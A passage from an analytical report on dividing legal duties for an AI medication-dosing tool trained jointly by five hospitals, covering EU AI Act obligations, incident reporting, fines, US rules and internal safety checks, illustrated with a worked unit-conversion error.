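No article requires a hospital to test the tool on its own patients before using it, although such tests can reveal serious failures. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis warning at a Michigan hospital. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed far worse than its developer had reported. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that only 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy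 on local data. The company could oblige hospitals to run these tests by requiring them in the instructions for use, which deployers of a high-risk system must follow.

### Three rules for assigning duties

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the case of the mixed-up units, that is hospital C. But applying the rule requires information that people may lack until after the accident. C did not know about the mix-up, and no regulator could have known either. If C and D both keep correct records but in different units, the cheapest remedy may be a conversion step in the company's training code, which nobody would think to add before the fault appeared.

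Calabresi proposed handling this kind of uncertainty by placing the cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the others to correct a mistaken assignment. In the five-hospital network, that is the company, because it has a contract with every hospital and can pay or require any of them to run a check. His proposal works less well for a loose research network in which no member has contracts with all the others.

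A simpler rule gives every duty to whoever controls the release, which is roughly what the AI Act does. But the company has no access to the data, so it may make promises it can't keep or demand access that would undo the network's privacy. It can still refuse to include an update unless the hospital has signed a report of its data check, and it can test drafts of the model without seeing any patient's record. These measures seem sufficient for errors that a test can reveal, but they don't help much with faults that nobody thought to test for.

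Making everyone jointly responsible avoids having to choose, but it invites free riding. Suppose a unit check costs hospital C EUR 15,000 a year and lowers the chance of a EUR 900,000 injury by five percentage points. On average it saves the network

$$0.05 \times 900{,}000 = 45{,}000$$

euros a year. If the five hospitals split every loss equally, C's part of that saving is EUR 9,000, so C is better off skipping the check, and the other four can reason the same way about their own records. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If members divide exactly what the team gains or loses, and nobody can observe each member's effort, no method of division gives all of them the right incentive.

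Holmström's remedy was to charge the whole team penalties that total more than the loss. If each hospital had to pay the full EUR 900,000, C would run the check, but few hospitals would join a network on those terms. Making the effort observable is better. The program that compares C's doses with published ranges can record whether C ran it, so C alone can be responsible for the check.

A mixture of the three rules seems best for this network. Each hospital should check its own records, and the company should decide on release and reject any update that arrives without a check. The power to halt the tool is the only one that everyone should hold, since one hospital can use that power without the others' help.

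### After release: using and monitoring the tool

*Article 26*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, sets out deployers' duties. Hospital E must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers are free to organise their own staff, but a hospital that gives a doctor twenty seconds per list would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. E must also make sure that the tool's input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. These data are the notes of the patient being treated, so the article does not make C answer for its training records.

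E must monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A patient may have ten years or more to claim under the product liability rules, so E would be wise to keep the logs longer. If E has reason to think that the tool is dangerous even when doctors follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the company and the authority without undue delay.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, describes organisations that regard deployers' duties under Article 26 as the vendor's job. Hospitals that helped to train a tool may be less likely to make that mistake, but each could still assume that another hospital is monitoring the tool.

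The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its lifetime. The company may add this work to the surveillance that device law already requires. Where relevant, it must also study how the tool interacts with other AI systems. This partly answers a question Schnurr raised with the example of four connected surgical systems, because each vendor would at least have to look for such interactions. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn after release. A model that five hospitals retrain every month carries much the same risks, even if people start each round of training.

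### After release: incidents and corrections

An incident can be serious even if an AI system leads only indirectly to death or serious harm to health, so a wrong draft that a doctor accepted can count. The hospital has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Article 73 of the AI Act gives the provider 15 days to report, or 10 after a death, about the same as device law, but only two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incomplete first report meets the deadline. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the aims of reporting include an early warning system and clear accountability for providers and, to some extent, users.

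But the child's injury would fall outside this duty, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The company would report the overdose under device law instead. It would have to report under the AI Act if, for example, the tool drafted worse doses for one ethnic group and this amounted to unlawful discrimination.

Under the article, a hospital that cannot reach the provider takes over the reporting duty, which could easily happen in a network whose members disagree about who the provider is. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The company should therefore save the faulty version before another round of training.

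Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definition of withdrawal, which only stops further supply. If the tool were already in use on five hospitals' wards, the provider would have to recall or disable it.

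Going back to an earlier version is not always enough. In the simplified example, the joint value of the parameter that only C's records affect is 0.90 after twenty-two rounds and 0.89 after twenty-one. The previous version would make almost the same mistake, so the hospitals should suspend the tool until the company has tested an older version or retrained the model.

The duties also start at different times. The duties on deployers and the duty to take corrective action will apply to medical devices from August 2028, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Incident reporting probably doesn't apply to any systems yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the European Union also postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. A tool released before August 2028 may stay exempt after that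 date as long as its design does not change significantly, but it is unclear whether monthly training counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Who can be fined

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the limit is EUR 15 million or 3% of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. Invented figures for the network show how uneven the results are:

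| Party | Role | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The company, a small firm with a turnover of EUR 40 million | Provider | EUR 1.2 million |
| Hospital E, if private with a turnover of EUR 800 million | Deployer | EUR 24 million |
| Hospital E, if public | Deployer | Whatever national law allows, which may be nothing |
| The base-model supplier, with a turnover of EUR 2 billion | Provider of a general-purpose model | EUR 60 million |
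| Hospital C, if it sends updates but never uses the tool | Supplier only | None listed |

These are upper limits. When setting the amount, authorities consider the harm done, whether the breach was negligent, how responsible each party was given the safeguards it had in place, and whether that party itself reported the problem.

Article 99 sets fines for providers, their representatives, importers, distributors, deployers and notified bodies. In July 2026 the European Union added fines for "providers and operators" that breach the duties to help a new provider and to make a written agreement with suppliers. Osborne Clarke's text defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A hospital that only supplies data or training updates is none of these, though lawmakers may have meant the change to reach both sides of a supply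 agreement.

So Article 99 appears to contain no penalty for such a supplier's breach of its duties. An authority could probably fine hospital C for refusing to sign the agreement only if C also used the tool on its own patients, which would make it a deployer. A court could read "operators" more broadly to give the amendment its full effect, but courts are usually reluctant to do this with a provision that imposes fines. C might still be fined for giving an authority false information, because the paragraph on false information does not specify who must have supplied it.

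Articles 72 and 73 are also missing from the list, so the penalty for a late incident report depends mainly on national law. However, a provider's duty to run a quality management system does cover reporting procedures.

A new joint company could escape more easily than its owners. Suppose five private hospitals found one this year with equal shares. It would probably count as a small firm, and it had no turnover last year. Since the lower limit applies, its maximum fine on a literal reading is 3% of nothing. (A firm that public bodies own to 25% or more generally doesn't count as small, so five public hospitals would not get this result.)

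### Reaching a network that is not a legal entity

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes that everyone involved has a clearly separate role. The paper is about AI that acts with little supervision, but that assumption is just as hard to maintain for a network of hospitals that supply, use and perhaps make the same tool.

An authority can order each hospital to stop using the tool without deciding what kind of entity the network is, because every hospital that uses the tool is a deployer and a legal entity. This takes five orders, or more if the hospitals are in several countries with separate authorities, but it works even if nobody admits to being the provider.

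Correcting the model is harder. An authority could treat the network as an "other body" and send its order to the coordinator, or treat each hospital as a provider. Whether it can fine the network itself depends on national law. German law, for example, allows fines against some associations that are not legal persons. Under EU competition law, an association that cannot pay its fine must ask its members for contributions, and the European Commission can eventually collect from firms whose representatives took part in the decision. The AI Act has no comparable rule, and adding one would be useful.

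If the national authority that supervises the dosing tool cannot get the information it needs about the base model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The tool can stay in use during those 30 days unless the authority orders otherwise or a hospital already has reason to suspend it.

### Duties of hospitals in the United States

US rules on clinical algorithms often apply directly to the hospital or doctor, but they mostly concern discrimination and disclosure. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation extends the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce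 the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left its provision on decision tools in place.

The dosing tool uses patients' ages, so it would be covered. When judging a hospital's efforts, the federal health department may consider whether the hospital customised the tool and what the developer told the hospital about possible bias. Hospitals that trained the tool together could hardly claim to be ordinary customers. But it isn't clear that confusing units is age discrimination. The argument that it is would be stronger if the network had tested doses for adults but not for children.

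Some states require human review or disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a notice on clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. This requirement does not cover a drafted medication list that only the doctor sees.

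Voluntary guidance sets out more detailed expectations than the law does. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance of AI, check tools for risk and bias, monitor them once they are in use and report safety events confidentially. A lawyer for an injured patient might use this advice to show what a careful hospital would have done.

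Public enforcement has so far given hospitals little guidance on how to divide these tasks. In a 2024 settlement, the Texas attorney general accused Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' notes at several Texas hospitals, of making misleading claims about how rarely the software produced serious errors. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks. The case concerned the vendor's claims to its customers, not the hospitals' own checks.

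### Checks inside the network

Researchers offer only limited help with designing internal checks. In the review by Mir and colleagues, 16 studies discussed governance. Of these, 12 covered privacy protocols and nine mentioned ethical review, usually with little detail on how to carry it out. The network has to decide for itself which checks an update must pass and who may stop a release.

**Automatic tests.** Under secure aggregation, the company can test only the combined model, but each hospital can test its own freshly trained version on a shared set of invented patients before masking the update. This would reveal C's error sooner. In the one-parameter example, the parameter after the first round is 1 in C's own version but only 0.10 in the joint model. C would send the company a signed result and nothing about its patients. A dishonest hospital could lie about its result, but C's error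 was unintentional.

A test with 30 cases for each of 400 drugs produces 12,000 drafts. A good model that makes one trivial slip per 1,000 drafts would make about 12 in the test, so a pass mark that allows no slips would block practically every version. It would be better to block a version only for gross errors, such as a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

**Staged release.** The company could give each new version to one hospital for two weeks before sending it to the others. This is a sensible precaution against common faults, but it does little about rare ones. On the earlier assumptions, the children's drug appears in one of every 10,000 notes and the model gets the unit wrong in 10% of those drafts, which makes one wrong draft per 100,000. If the first hospital produces 200 lists a day, or 2,800 in two weeks, the chance of seeing the error even once is

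$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{2800} \approx 0.028$$

or less than 3%. With all five hospitals producing 200 lists a day, the error would still appear only about once in 100 days.

**Warnings and hard stops.** A check that detects a wrong dose can still fail if people can ignore it. Robert Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015) recounts how a 16-year-old at a San Francisco hospital received 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. A doctor had typed the dose in milligrams into a field set to milligrams per kilogram. The software warned both the doctor and a pharmacist, who clicked past the warnings, and a nurse gave the boy all the tablets. He had a seizure but survived. Clinicians see so many warnings that ignoring them becomes routine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reports that clinicians override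 between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. If a dose is ten times the published maximum, the software should block the order until a second person confirms it.

**The right to suspend.** Under the AI Act, hospital E has to suspend only its own use. It also has to tell the company and the authority, and the company then informs the other hospitals. If a contract gives E the right to suspend the tool everywhere, the suspension takes effect faster when E also has to warn hospitals A to D directly. The contract should protect a hospital that raises a false alarm in good faith, or each may wait for another to report a problem first.

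Exclusion is best kept for hospitals that falsify their test results or repeatedly refuse to run the tests. Excluding a hospital does not repair the model, and an honest hospital that fears exclusion might hide a mistake.

### Which check would have caught the unit error

| Check | Whose | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing recorded doses with published ranges | Hospital C | Yes, before the first round |
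| Testing C's own version before masking the update | Hospital C | Very likely, if the test included the drug |
| Testing the combined model with 30 cases per drug | The company | With a probability of about 96% |
| A two-week release at one hospital | The company and that hospital | With a probability of about 3% |
| Drafting lists for 1,000 random past patients | Hospital E | With a probability of about 1% |
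| A hard stop on extreme doses | Hospital E | Yes, if the software holds the drug's range |
| Reviewing the draft | The doctor at hospital E | It should have, but the doctor accepted the dose |

The range check on C's records was the easiest and earliest of these measures. C should have run it, and the company should have refused C's updates until C had done so. The company's own failure to test children's doses is arguably more serious, because it needed no one's permission or records to run that test, and it alone decided when the tool was ready for all five hospitals. E could have installed a hard stop without waiting for C or the company. That would probably have protected the child, but the faulty model would have stayed in use at the other hospitals.
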